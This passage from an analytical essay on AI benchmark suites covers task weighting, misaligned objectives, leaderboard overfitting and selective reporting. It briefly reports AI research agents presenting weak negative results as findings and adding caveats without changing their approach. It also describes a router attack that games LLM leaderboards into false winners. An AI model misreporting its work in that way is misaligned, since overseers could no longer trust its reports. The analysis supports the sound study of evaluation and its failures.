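If the suite measures only passing tests, then v = (1, 0) and Mv = (4, −1), so the score goes up by 4 and readability gets worse by 1.

The designer can reduce the damage by rewarding tests less. If the suite leaves out readability, the best weight on passing tests falls from 0.8 to 0.6. If readability were also worth four times as much as passing tests, the best weight would be zero, as with Holmström and Milgrom's flat salary, and the designer would do better not to publish a score.

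Adding readability to the suite doesn't fully solve the problem. When the two tasks matter equally, the best weights are 0.625 and 0.125. Readability still gets worse by 0.5 because the improvement in passing tests is worth more than the loss.

Whether −1 is the right number is an empirical question. If it were +1, readability would improve by 1 even though it has no weight, as one would expect if a single general ability drove both tasks. A designer who leaves out a task is therefore assuming the sign of a number that the suite doesn't measure.

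### How far can neglect go?

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) analyse a more extreme version of the problem. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always wants more of each, but a robot's fixed goal includes only some of them. Once the robot reaches the limit of what is possible overall, increasing one attribute means reducing another.

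Their first theorem is that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its goal will be at its lowest possible level. Otherwise, the robot could lower one of these attributes slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the goal, so it wouldn't have finished optimising.

That may not be a disaster, since the lowest level might be tolerable. Their second theorem gives the conditions under which it is a disaster. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to an impossible or undesirable state, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. The person then ends up worse off than any given level, whichever attributes the goal includes and however the robot optimises.

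They illustrate the model with a system that recommends online content and affects four attributes: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of the four, none can fall below zero, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose the values start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, and the system optimises only revenue and engagement. If those two rise equally while diversity and well-being fall equally, the total rises from 16 to 20, when all four are at 5, then falls to 14.1, when diversity and well-being reach zero. The combined score for revenue and engagement rises throughout, from 2 to 14.1, so someone watching only that score couldn't tell when the total had started to fall.

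It would be a mistake to conclude that every ability missing from a suite will collapse.

The theorems assume that making one attribute worse always frees resources for another, which is false if two tasks draw on the same ability. They also assume a fixed limit on what is possible, but better methods and more computing power keep moving that limit for AI developers. Developers also rarely optimise a suite fully, partly because customers complain about things that no suite measures. The theorems still show that a rising score can stop being evidence of rising value, and that the score itself doesn't show when this happens.

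Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. The robot could hold every omitted attribute constant, but someone would need to monitor a long and partly unknown list. Or the person could keep revising the goal. If the robot wastes nothing, and the goal always names the attributes where a small improvement currently matters most, then small gains on the goal also make the person better off. For a suite, the second remedy means changing the tasks before developers have optimized for them much, and knowing which neglected ability now matters most to improve.

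*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares reward functions to contracts, which people sometimes leave incomplete on purpose because they expect to renegotiate once they know more. A gap in a task suite is likewise less worrying if someone has planned to revisit it.

### An audit of a real suite

Haupt and colleagues also tried to find out what an existing suite rewards. They chose OLMES, a standard collection of multiple-choice benchmarks that covers general knowledge, common sense and mathematics.

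Haupt and colleagues estimated the value of each question using a survey of 1,500 workers, who rated how much they would like AI to automate particular tasks in their jobs and how much human involvement they wanted to keep. They grouped these tasks into 24 broad activities, such as scheduling work or interpreting information for others. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, then listed the five activities most relevant to each question, once for an AI working alone and once for an AI working with a person. A question scored highly if workers wanted AI's help with the activities on its list.

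The survey identified some activities where workers welcome AI in both roles. In the version with AI working alone, the model assigned only 6% of the total relevance to these activities. Between 27% and 29% went to activities where workers want little or no AI involvement. These percentages are not shares of questions, since each question spreads its relevance over five activities.

Mathematics questions scored lower than general-knowledge questions at almost every point in the distribution, though the result for AI working alone was only just statistically significant. Haupt and colleagues also plotted a sample of 317 questions, in which every mathematics question had a general-knowledge question that workers' preferences favoured over it in both versions. This is weaker evidence, because the same was true of about 97% of the general-knowledge questions. Only eight questions in the sample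 were exceptions, and since just 52 of the 317 were about mathematics, eight picked at random would include no mathematics questions nearly a quarter of the time.

Even that doesn't show that mathematics deserves little weight, because the audit values each question separately and leaves out any effect that practising mathematics has on other abilities. In the model, those effects are the off-diagonal entries of M.

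The audit also compared three ways of improving a model's answers. Supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) was cheapest for 50% of the questions, reinforcement learning for 35% and pretraining for 14%. The median cost was 29 times as high for the questions where pretraining was cheapest as for those where fine-tuning was. Haupt and colleagues worry that equal weights encourage developers to focus on the cheap questions. Unless the expensive questions are more valuable or less noisy, their own formula would strengthen that incentive, because it gives more weight to questions where answers are easier to improve.

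The estimates for single questions are also very uncertain. One question about dog tricks ranks 1,489th out of roughly 15,000 for ease of improvement, with an interval from 194th to 13,373rd.

Haupt and colleagues disclose most of the limits. They surveyed only workers, leaving out consumers, students and anyone worried about safety. Replacing Claude with GPT-5.2 as the judge changed the order of the questions considerably, with rank correlations of 0.67 for AI working alone and 0.50 for AI working with a person. On a sample of 28 questions, two human judges assigned 8.5% and 10.2% of the relevance to the welcome activities, about twice as much as Claude did.

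The models in the audit were also very small by current standards. The noise estimates come from models with 410 million parameters. These models answered the median question in MMLU, a test of general knowledge, correctly in 16% of runs, below the 25% expected from random guessing. MMLU looked much less noisy than the commonsense test HellaSwag, but that may not hold for models that can answer the questions.

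Finally, the audit gives each question separate marks for value, cost and noise, but never calculates v*. The marks are enough to identify questions that look weak, but not to determine how much each question should count.

### What it takes to get into a suite

So far we have taken the list of tasks as given and considered only how a designer weights them. But designers usually choose the list by rules too, and often nobody presents those rules as part of the goal.

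GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), an influential suite from 2018, is an early example. Seven of its nine tasks gave the model two pieces of text and asked how they were related, for instance whether one implied the other or answered a question in it. The other two asked whether a sentence was grammatical and whether a film review was positive. Two of the seven text-pair tasks were originally a reading-comprehension test and a set of pronoun puzzles, which GLUE's creators converted into pairs of texts.

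This format was practical because one kind of model could attempt every task and a program could score the answers. But no task required a model to write a paragraph or hold a conversation. A researcher could move up the leaderboard for "general language understanding" by making a model better at comparing sentences. Raji, Bender and colleagues criticized suites that claim to measure general abilities for this kind of mismatch.

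Psychologists would call this a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) checked 445 language-model benchmarks for construct validity with 29 expert reviewers. Most of the benchmark papers defined the ability they were testing, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% of the papers offered any evidence that the benchmark measured that ability, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

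The choice of questions can narrow what a test measures in ways that are easy to miss. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. Its questions use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score may not predict how well the model handles larger numbers.

The most common rule is probably that a program must be able to check the answer to a task. Bean and colleagues found that 81% of the benchmarks they reviewed used exact matching for at least part of the score, and 41% used nothing else. Only 13% used human ratings. The review covers papers up to 2024, so it misses the recent growth in tests of AI agents, but many of those tests have the same restriction.

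METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, is well known for a graph of the length of software tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks would take a skilled person. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR acknowledged that all the tasks were automatically scorable, and that this tends to make them less open-ended and reduce "the need for sensible value judgments".

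Cost also restricts the list. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour to establish how long a task takes. One attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and METR would have to find an experienced programmer willing to spend a month on it.

### Checkable work and everything else

The evidence from 2026 suggests that models are worse at work that is hard to check, so restricting a suite to checkable tasks matters more than it would if they were equally good at both.

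METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), METR found that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but that models are weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. In one test, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

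In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested the difference more directly. They took the research questions from two unpublished papers and gave each to an AI agent, with six days and $3,000 of credit for using the model. The papers' original authors then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

The agents did all the engineering without help, but both papers were clear rejections, with overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. When automated reviewers criticised the work, the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing the approach. In both cases, the agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half the money unspent.

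Two papers are a small sample, the reviewers knew an AI had written them, and the agents used models from mid-2026 that better ones have since replaced. Still, the failures help explain what a checkable task leaves out. Turning a research problem into a number to improve requires deciding what would count as an answer. That decision was much of what the agents got wrong, and they don't have to make it when a benchmark has a fixed metric.

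Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) go further in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describing a "growing chasm" between checkable and open-ended tasks. All three also worked on the study of the two papers, so this isn't independent support for it. The gap seems well established, but it is less clear that it is growing, since a single experiment can't show a trend.

Suites and training are likely to reinforce each other. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check each answer, so the property that gets a task into a suite also makes it easy to train on. In the terms of Haupt and colleagues' model, checkable tasks tend to have low noise and high improvability. The formula for a single risk-averse developer would favour them even if open-ended work mattered just as much. A designer can therefore have sound reasons to fill a suite with checkable tasks, but users can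 still be wrong to treat the score as a measure of useful work in general.

Open-ended evaluations also take a lot of expert time. Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers because they needed experts who had already spent months on the same question, and each review took days. An automatic test, by contrast, can run thousands of times. A suite that used both kinds of evaluation would probably have few open-ended tasks and noisy scores on them, so its designers would still be under pressure to give those tasks little weight.

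### Every measurement leaves something out

One objection is that no test can include everything. A thermometer doesn't measure humidity, and nobody calls it biased. If every suite has to select tasks, pointing out that a particular suite does so isn't much of a criticism.

Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) reviewed about 100 critical studies in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* and concluded that no benchmark is neutral. That alone is not a reason to reject any particular benchmark. But while people know that a thermometer measures only temperature, suites with names like "general language understanding" invite broader conclusions. It is therefore fair to ask whether their designers stated how they chose the tasks, gave a good reason, and let others challenge the choice.

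METR deserves credit for disclosing that it used only tasks that can be scored automatically, but people share its graph without that caveat. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's list of differences between its tasks and real ones, and complains that people still share the graph as evidence that AI will soon replace much of the workforce. Witkin concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether that will happen. This seems too strong, because completing long software tasks is surely some evidence about software jobs, though it is much weaker evidence about jobs where success is hard to define.

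The research company SemiAnalysis released a suite called GDPx in November 2026. According to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*, it covers eleven fields and deliberately skips government, real estate and insurance, because SemiAnalysis expects early AI revenue to come from elsewhere. An insurer can therefore see that the suite wasn't made with insurance in mind. But SemiAnalysis's reason for choosing the eleven fields doesn't explain why the suite counts them all equally.

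Haupt and colleagues' audit makes its value judgement unusually easy to challenge. They say whose preferences they used and have released their code, so someone who thinks students or patients matter more than workers could substitute another survey and see which questions are affected. Few suites allow this. A critic can work out the weights from most suites' published scores, but not the value judgement those weights are supposed to reflect.

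How much this matters depends on what people use the suite for. A company that dislikes the tasks in a public leaderboard can test models on its own work instead. But Eriksson and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act gives benchmarks a role in deciding which general-purpose models pose a systemic risk. Neither developers nor the people the law is meant to protect can opt out of that decision, so both have a much stronger claim than that company does to know why a task is in the suite and to argue for adding another.

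## Have research communities overfitted their fixed suites?

A research field can end up optimizing for a suite without anyone deciding to, unlike a company that does so on purpose. Suppose a hundred groups each make a small change to the best published image classifier and test the result on the same 10,000 images. The groups whose scores went up publish, the others try something else, and the next year everyone starts from the published designs. Although nobody has trained on the answers, the field has kept some changes that were just lucky on those images along with the good ideas.

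This is a form of item overfitting, and how bad it gets depends on how people use the scores. Suppose someone submits 1,000 sheets of coin-flip answers to 4,000 yes-or-no questions whose answers are secret. The best sheet will score about 52.6% by luck. They could do better by keeping every sheet that scored above 50% and answering each question by majority vote among them. Each of those sheets is right slightly more than half the time, and the vote adds up these slight advantages. The combined sheet will score about 61%, but it would still score only about 50% on new questions.

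Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, calculate how far a leaderboard can mislead. With k submissions and n questions, picking the best submission inflates the score by roughly √(log k / n), while taking a majority vote among the submissions that beat chance inflates it by roughly √(k / n). So in theory, a popular test could stop being informative long before anyone noticed.

### Fresh tests for old benchmarks

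By 2019, researchers had been competing for almost a decade on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images in ten classes. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for both, taking new images from the same sources and following the original labelling instructions. They then tested models from that decade on 10,000 new ImageNet images and 2,000 new CIFAR-10 images.

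Every model did worse on the new test sets, losing 11 to 14 points of accuracy on ImageNet, or about five years of progress, and 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10. The newest models tended to lose slightly less than older ones, whereas overfitting should have hurt them most, because their designers had the most earlier scores to learn from. On ImageNet, AlexNet, from 2012, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, and the best model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. Each extra point on the old test went with about 1.1 extra points on the new one for ImageNet, and about 1.7 for CIFAR-10.

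Recht and colleagues think the new images were a little harder. When they used only the easiest of the ImageNet images they had collected, accuracies returned almost exactly to their original levels.

The steep slope on CIFAR-10 is weaker evidence against overfitting than it looks, because a model that gets 98% right has few errors to begin with. The best CIFAR-10 model made almost three times as many errors on the new images (4.5% instead of 1.6%), while the weakest one in the summary of results made less than twice as many (26.9% instead of 14.4%). The stable ranking is stronger evidence. If the recent gains had mostly been luck with the old images, newer models would have had little advantage on the new ones, but the order barely changed. At the top of ImageNet, the leader dropped to third and the fourth-placed model came first, but only 0.4 points had separated those two on the old images.

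Two image benchmarks could be a special case, and new images may be harder than the originals. Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, avoids both problems. It usually splits each test set at random into a public part and a private part. Competitors see their public scores throughout the competition, but their private scores stay hidden until the end and decide the winner. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two scores in 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions.

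"A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning" looks most closely at the 34 Kaggle competitions scored on plain accuracy. In all but one, the private score rose almost one for one with the public score, and in the exception the split turned out not to be properly random. In the four competitions with the most submissions (up to 35,247), the scores of the top 10% differed by at most about one percentage point. The competitions with large gaps between public and private scores mostly had tiny test sets. One had a public test set of 90 examples, and another had about 4,000 examples that came from seven people.

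There may still have been some overfitting. In most of the largest competitions, the gaps were bigger than a simple model of chance predicts, especially among the top submissions. But with hundreds of thousands of test examples, a gap can be statistically clear and still too small to matter. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum to protect against overfitting.

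Kaggle may understate how much ordinary research overfits, though. Competitors know that the private score decides who wins, so they have good reason to distrust a lucky public score, while a researcher who publishes a benchmark result usually faces no second test. Still, *A Meta-Analysis* covers many kinds of data and models, and a later review, *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), also found that public and private scores generally move together, although both can vary considerably.

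### Why the tests held up

One explanation is that researchers ignore most of the information in the scores. Blum and Hardt designed a leaderboard, the Ladder, that withholds this information deliberately. It compares each submission with the record so far. If the submission beats the record by more than a fixed step, the leaderboard publishes the new score. Otherwise it just repeats the old record:

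Rₜ = [sₜ] if sₜ > Rₜ₋₁ + η, and Rₜ = Rₜ₋₁ otherwise

Here sₜ is the score of submission t on the hidden questions, Rₜ is what the leaderboard shows, η is the step, and the square brackets mean rounding to the nearest multiple of η.

Our guesser can no longer tell which sheets scored slightly above 50%, so the majority vote has little information to combine. If the step is one percentage point, the record can rise only about 100 times, however many submissions arrive. The guesser learns only when it rose and by how much. Blum and Hardt show that (1/η + 2) log₂(4k/η) bits are enough to write down this history. With a one-point step, that is about 1,900 bits for a thousand submissions and 2,900 for a million, an increase of only about half.

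In the worst case, the Ladder's error therefore grows roughly with the cube root of (log k) / n, far slower than √(k / n) when k is large. Blum and Hardt suggest that this may also explain why test sets often remain reliable despite heavy use. Someone who uses a test only to check whether a new method beats the old record by a wide margin is effectively following the Ladder's procedure.

They also tried the Ladder on 1,785 submissions to a real Kaggle competition, and the ranking hardly changed. That competition had little overfitting, so the trial mainly shows that the Ladder does no harm in such a contest. The evidence that it prevents overfitting comes from the proof and simulated attacks.

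The protection also has limits. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the test data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts a competitor holds. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a weakness that causes severe overfitting when the test set is small.

### With many weightings, there are many records

The Ladder protects against overfitting because there is only one record to beat. But a suite can have a different record for every way of weighting its tasks, and buyers have good reasons to want different weights. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) asked what happens to that protection when a leaderboard has to accommodate all of these weightings.

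They give an example with three systems and two tasks. The numbers are losses, so lower is better.

| System | Task 1 | Task 2 | Equal weights | Task 2 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Second | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Third | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

With equal weights, the second system beats the first by 0.1 and sets a record. The third doesn't set a record, so a Ladder that used equal weights would reveal nothing about it. But for someone who cares only about task 2, the third system beats the old record by 0.3. A leaderboard that serves both this user and one who weights the tasks equally has to reveal something about all three systems.

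With more tasks, many more systems can take turns setting a record under some weighting. Let d be the number of tasks or other criteria, and let n be the number of test questions needed to report the best score so far accurately under any weighting a user might request. For a fixed level of accuracy, Allouah and Duchi prove that in the worst case:

- n grows like log k if d stays fixed
- n grows like √k once d is at least C log k, where C is a constant

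Going from a thousand submissions to a million doubles log k but multiplies √k by about 32. An evaluator who reports an accurate score for every submission would also face √k growth, so reporting only records no longer helps. For this to happen, d only has to grow like log k.

The same √k growth appears even if the leaderboard shows only an approximately best model, without any scores. The risk comes mainly from letting users combine the tasks however they like. If they can compare models on only one task at a time, the growth is much harder to trigger, because d would then have to be about as large as k.

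We can't tell from these worst-case results whether a suite with five or ten tasks is vulnerable, so Allouah and Duchi also attacked four real suites, using stored results from language models. They picked two models with different strengths and built thousands of "routers", each of which chooses one of the two models at random for each question. The final router again uses a majority vote, sending each question to the model that most of the successful routers chose for it.

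They compared two kinds of feedback. With scalar feedback, the leaderboard shows only new records in the overall score. With Pareto feedback, it shows a router's score on every task, unless an earlier submission was at least as good on all of them and better on at least one. A false winner is a final router that beats all the genuine models on the questions used for feedback but not on held-out questions from the same tasks. The score gap is the largest difference during a trial between the best published score and the best score on the held-out questions. The table gives its 90th percentile over 250 trials.

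| Suite | False-winner rate, Pareto | False-winner rate, scalar | Score gap, Pareto (points) | Score gap, scalar (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 0.932 | 0.560 | 6.36 | 3.86 |
| LiveBench | 0.884 | 0.760 | 10.54 | 7.22 |
| HELM Lite | 0.992 | 0.008 | 4.62 | 2.00 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard, version 1 | 1.000 | 0.612 | 11.93 | 3.48 |
| Average | 0.952 | 0.485 | 8.36 | 4.14 |

The final router didn't come first on the held-out questions in any trial. Pareto feedback was clearly worse on all four suites, but scalar feedback also did badly on all of them except HELM Lite. Publishing only records doesn't seem to protect much against someone determined to cheat.

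A leaderboard produces fewer false winners if it requires a bigger improvement before revealing anything. On HELM Capabilities, a margin of half a percentage point cut the false-winner rate to 67% with Pareto feedback and to 8% with scalar feedback. But too large a margin also hides real improvements.

The attack used 32,768 random routers on every suite except LiveBench, where it used 2,048. Ordinary developers don't submit random routers in such numbers. Allouah and Duchi say they have found a vulnerability but don't know how often normal development encounters it. To find out, someone would have to trace which comparisons guided which models and then check the gains on fresh questions. Until then, the reassuring results from ImageNet are only weak evidence about suites with many tasks, because ImageNet researchers were mostly trying to improve a single score.

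Publishing the score on each task makes a suite more useful to buyers who disagree with its official weights. But the more of these scores a leaderboard publishes, the more developers can learn about the hidden questions.

### Fresh questions can't test the choice of tasks

Everything so far concerns overfitting to questions. Recht and colleagues copied ImageNet's classes, sources and labelling rules as closely as they could, which was the right way to test whether models had adapted to particular images. But if the field had become very good at labelling photographs from Flickr and had neglected other kinds of vision, the new test set would have rewarded the same specialisation, and researchers would have needed held-out tasks to detect it.

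Hardt found that ImageNet rankings tend to carry over to other datasets, which is reassuring. We have less reason to expect the same of every suite, because a suite has far fewer tasks than a test set has questions. Suppose 100 equally good methods compete, and each method's results vary from task to task with a standard deviation of 1. If all the variation is independent, luck will inflate the best average over 57 tasks by about 0.33. With 10,000 questions and the same variation, the figure would be about 0.025, roughly thirteen times smaller. This is only a rough guide, because real tasks aren't a random sample and rival methods are often similar.

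### Atari

Atari games are a good case to study because the suite's creators anticipated overfitting. In *The Arcade Learning Environment*, Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) turned old Atari 2600 games into a test of general ability. Much of the research using these games is in reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards such as points. Bellemare and colleagues set aside five games for development, including Space Invaders and Seaquest, and picked 50 test games at random from 123 suitable ones. Researchers were supposed to tune their methods on the five development games and then, ideally, run them on the test games only once.

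The test games revealed a weakness in DISCO, one of the five learning methods Bellemare and colleagues tried, which looked for objects on the screen. It was mediocre on the development games, scoring 755 on Asterix, where the best method scored 987, and 422 on Seaquest, where the best scored 665. On Zaxxon, one of the test games, it scored 70 and the best method scored 3,365. DISCO came third of five on Boxing, another test game, but Bellemare and colleagues report a dramatic drop overall. Anyone who had seen only the development results would have thought it slightly worse than the other methods.

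Within about five years, researchers had stopped consistently keeping the two sets of games apart. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) found that some researchers chose their settings using the entire suite, and some chose separate settings for each game. Machado and colleagues warned that methods could overfit to the games because the standard suite had only 60 of them, and asked researchers to go back to tuning on one set and testing on another.

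The original games had no randomness, so an agent could get a high score by memorising a sequence of moves. Machado and colleagues also added "sticky actions", which sometimes make the game repeat the agent's previous move, so that memorised sequences stop working. But sticky actions don't stop designers from tuning a method to all 60 games.

The advice to tune on some games and test on others doesn't seem to have had much effect. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, says the practice has become less common and researchers now often report results on the same games they used for tuning. To save computation, many use only a subset of the games, which varies between papers. Atari-5 was an attempt to standardise the subset, but it doesn't by itself separate development from testing.

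Some of the tuning is now built into the standard software, so researchers who start from it inherit choices that other people made with these games in mind. DQN, the agent that made the suite famous in 2015, clipped every reward to between −1 and 1, so it received the same reward for gaining 1 point as for gaining 1,000. The usual defaults also show the agent four frames at a time and repeat each action for four frames. Castro found that changing the frame settings can greatly change DQN's performance.

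Researchers can also mistake the benefits of tuning for those of a better idea. SimPLe seemed to beat the older algorithm Rainbow when agents could learn from only about two hours of play. Then other researchers tuned Rainbow properly for that setting, and it proved significantly stronger. Dehghani and colleagues describe how this can affect a whole field. Once a method becomes popular, more people work on improving it, so its scores rise further, and nobody finds out what the same effort would have achieved with a less popular method.

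Castro worries that overfitting to Atari has made reinforcement learning less useful elsewhere, and points out that most if not all successful real-world applications have needed a team of experts. Overfitting could explain that, but so could reinforcement learning being difficult to apply. Castro quotes a textbook that made the same complaint in 1998, fourteen years before the Atari suite existed, so Atari can't have caused the original problem, though it might have prolonged it.

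Castro also wants to keep the games. Professional designers made them to entertain people, so reinforcement-learning researchers could not tailor the tasks to their own methods. Castro recommends tuning on some games, comparing algorithms on others, and paying less attention to the overall score.

### Letting a program do the tuning

Oh, Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind automated part of what the Atari community had been doing by hand. Their paper, *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (*Nature*, December 2025), describes a program that used 57 Atari games to search for a learning rule, the procedure by which an agent updates itself after each experience. The program found a rule called Disco57, which is unrelated to the older DISCO method. According to a summary, *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), Disco57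 beat earlier hand-designed rules on Atari with an interquartile mean of 13.86, an average that leaves out the top and bottom quarters of the results.

The Atari score isn't evidence against overfitting, since the program had optimised the rule on those games. The results on other suites are more useful. Google DeepMind's project page, *disco rl*, describes tests on ProcGen, a suite of computer-generated game levels, and DMLab-30, a suite of tasks in 3D worlds, neither of which the search had used. According to the summary, the rule also transferred to Crafter and NetHack, two games that require exploration and planning.

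This is good evidence against the most pessimistic view of fixed suites. The program optimised for Atari much more directly than any group of researchers could, and the rule it found still worked elsewhere. But all the new tests were games or similar simulations, so they don't show how well the rule would steer a stratospheric balloon, one of the real applications of reinforcement learning. A rule that transfers well can also still be worse on NetHack than one found using a different suite.

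The next experiment suggests that the choice of games did matter. The team repeated the search with a larger and more varied set of environments, including ProcGen, and it produced a stronger rule, Disco103. If the 57 Atari games had already contained everything a general learning rule needs, adding environments shouldn't have helped much. But we can't be sure whether the variety or the size of the new set made the difference. And since the search used ProcGen, a high score there no longer shows that the rule works on unfamiliar tasks.

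### Preparing for the kind of question

Developers of language models can specialise much faster than the Atari community did, because they can choose training data that resembles the tasks they expect their models to be tested on. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) calls this training on the test task and distinguishes it from training on the test questions themselves, which most people would consider cheating.

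Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared older and newer open-weight models on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Among models trained with similar amounts of computation, the newer ones scored higher. When they gave all the models the same fine-tuning, as Hardt recommends, this advantage largely disappeared. Much of the newer models' lead seems to have come from better preparation for these kinds of questions.

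A fresh set of GSM8K problems wouldn't have revealed this, because the newer models really were better at school mathematics. But equal preparation can't show whether the extra practice made them worse at anything else. The models are also old, and developers now put far more effort into the later stages of training, so the effect could be much larger or smaller today.

To find out whether there was a downside, researchers would have to test the same models on tasks their developers hadn't prepared for. That is harder than it was with Atari, where anyone could set aside 50 games. Developers can train on almost any kind of published task, and outsiders usually can't see which ones they chose.

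## How does pressure move from the tasks to their selection?

Once a developer has made the easy improvements on a suite, each further point takes more work. X, the imaginary system that scores 90 at chess, can gain at most ten more points at it, however much its developers spend. At some point, they will find it easier to influence which tasks people test, what the system is trained on or which results the public sees.

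Adding the second board game extends X's lead over Y from 1.7 points to 8.75. To get the same lead on the original three tasks, X's developers would have to raise its score on one of them by about 21 points, for example from 40 to 61 on translation. That might take a year of research, whereas they might get the board game added by sending the organisers one persuasive email.

More generally, let dᵢ be X's lead over Y on task i, so that its overall lead is Σ wᵢdᵢ. Small changes in performance and in weights alter the overall lead by about

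Σ wᵢΔdᵢ + Σ dᵢΔwᵢ

The sum on the left is what X gains by doing better on the tasks. The sum on the right is what it gains when weight moves towards tasks where it already leads, which doesn't require a better system.

Nobody has to plan this. If a marketing team picks the test results that look best, and engineers then build training tasks that resemble those tests, both are doing their jobs, but the weights still drift towards whatever the company is good at.

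### Choosing five results out of twenty

Selective reporting is the easiest route, because a developer can run many benchmarks and announce only some of them. Suppose two systems are equally good, and the differences between their scores on 20 benchmarks are independent draws from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3 points. If one developer reports only the five benchmarks where its system did best against the other, its expected average lead is about 3.6 points, or 1.2 standard deviations.

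The rival can report its own best five and also show a lead of 1.2. Every number in both announcements would be correct.

An ordinary significance test wouldn't help. The average of five benchmarks picked at random would have a standard error of 1/√5, or 0.45. A reader who treated the reported five as a random sample would conclude that luck was very unlikely to explain a lead of 2.7 standard errors. Even a system that was really worse by half a standard deviation would show an average lead of 0.7 on its best five. The effect grows with the number of benchmarks to choose from. The best five of 50 would show a lead of about 1.7 between equal systems.

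Real benchmarks overlap, which reduces the effect. If the differences had a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the average lead on the best five would fall to about 0.86.

Experiments with real datasets give similar results. Roque, Soares and colleagues compared 13 forecasting methods on 13 standard datasets in *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* (2024). By choosing which four datasets to report, about as many as most papers in the field use, they could make any of 46% of the methods come first and any of 77% come in the top three. The top-three figure was still 77% with six datasets. *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking* (2018) used 66 datasets on which gradient boosting beats logistic regression on average. Reporting only the five datasets most favourable to logistic regression reversed the result.

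Roque and colleagues count a small random choice of datasets as cherry-picking too, since it can mislead readers just as badly as a deliberate one. It is also hard for readers to tell the two apart. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) illustrates this with an invented, worthless method that clearly beats the baseline on 20 hand-picked datasets. A reader who sees such results in a paper can't know whether someone chose the datasets before or after seeing the results.

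### What developers leave out

AI companies choose which results to announce, but their reasons are usually unclear. According to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 reported no scores on the general-knowledge test MMLU or the mathematics test MATH-500. Saturation is a good reason to drop both, since several leading models already score above 90 on MMLU. But companies might also omit a test because it is expensive or doesn't suit their marketing. The omission matters whatever the motive, because Indian models have their best results on these two tests.

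The evidence is better for social effects such as bias and energy use. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) read 186 reports that developers published with their models and scored the detail on each topic from 0 to 3. The average score for environmental impact fell from 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 in the third quarter of 2025. A company that has reported its energy use before presumably still knows how to measure it, so difficulty is unlikely to explain the fall.

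The trend for bias is less clear. The average fell to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025 but rose to 1.09 in the next. Each quarter includes a different mix of companies, so comparisons within companies are more informative. Meta described its bias tests in detail for OPT and the first two generations of Llama, but only vaguely for its most recent release in the study.

Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people from organisations that develop models. One from a for-profit company said that evaluations often run only if they help product adoption, affect business metrics or satisfy a regulator. Another said that companies report nothing about the environment because they don't want to look bad. The interviews show that at least some omissions are strategic, but ten are too few to establish how common these motives are.

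When developers report on bias, they often use a single test to represent the whole subject. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) looked at which of its 56 benchmarks appeared in recent model releases. Whenever developers assessed bias in a release, they used a question-answering test called BBQ, either alone or with one other measure.

Developers' choices can also influence which benchmarks auditors examine. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) looks for faults in benchmarks, some of which it chose because they appeared in at least two of five recent release reports. It takes this to mean that several developers independently considered the benchmark important. This is a sensible way to find influential tests, but the choices may not be very independent, since a company that leaves out a rival's headline benchmark invites questions. Benchmarks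 for abilities that no company advertises are also less likely to be audited.

### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

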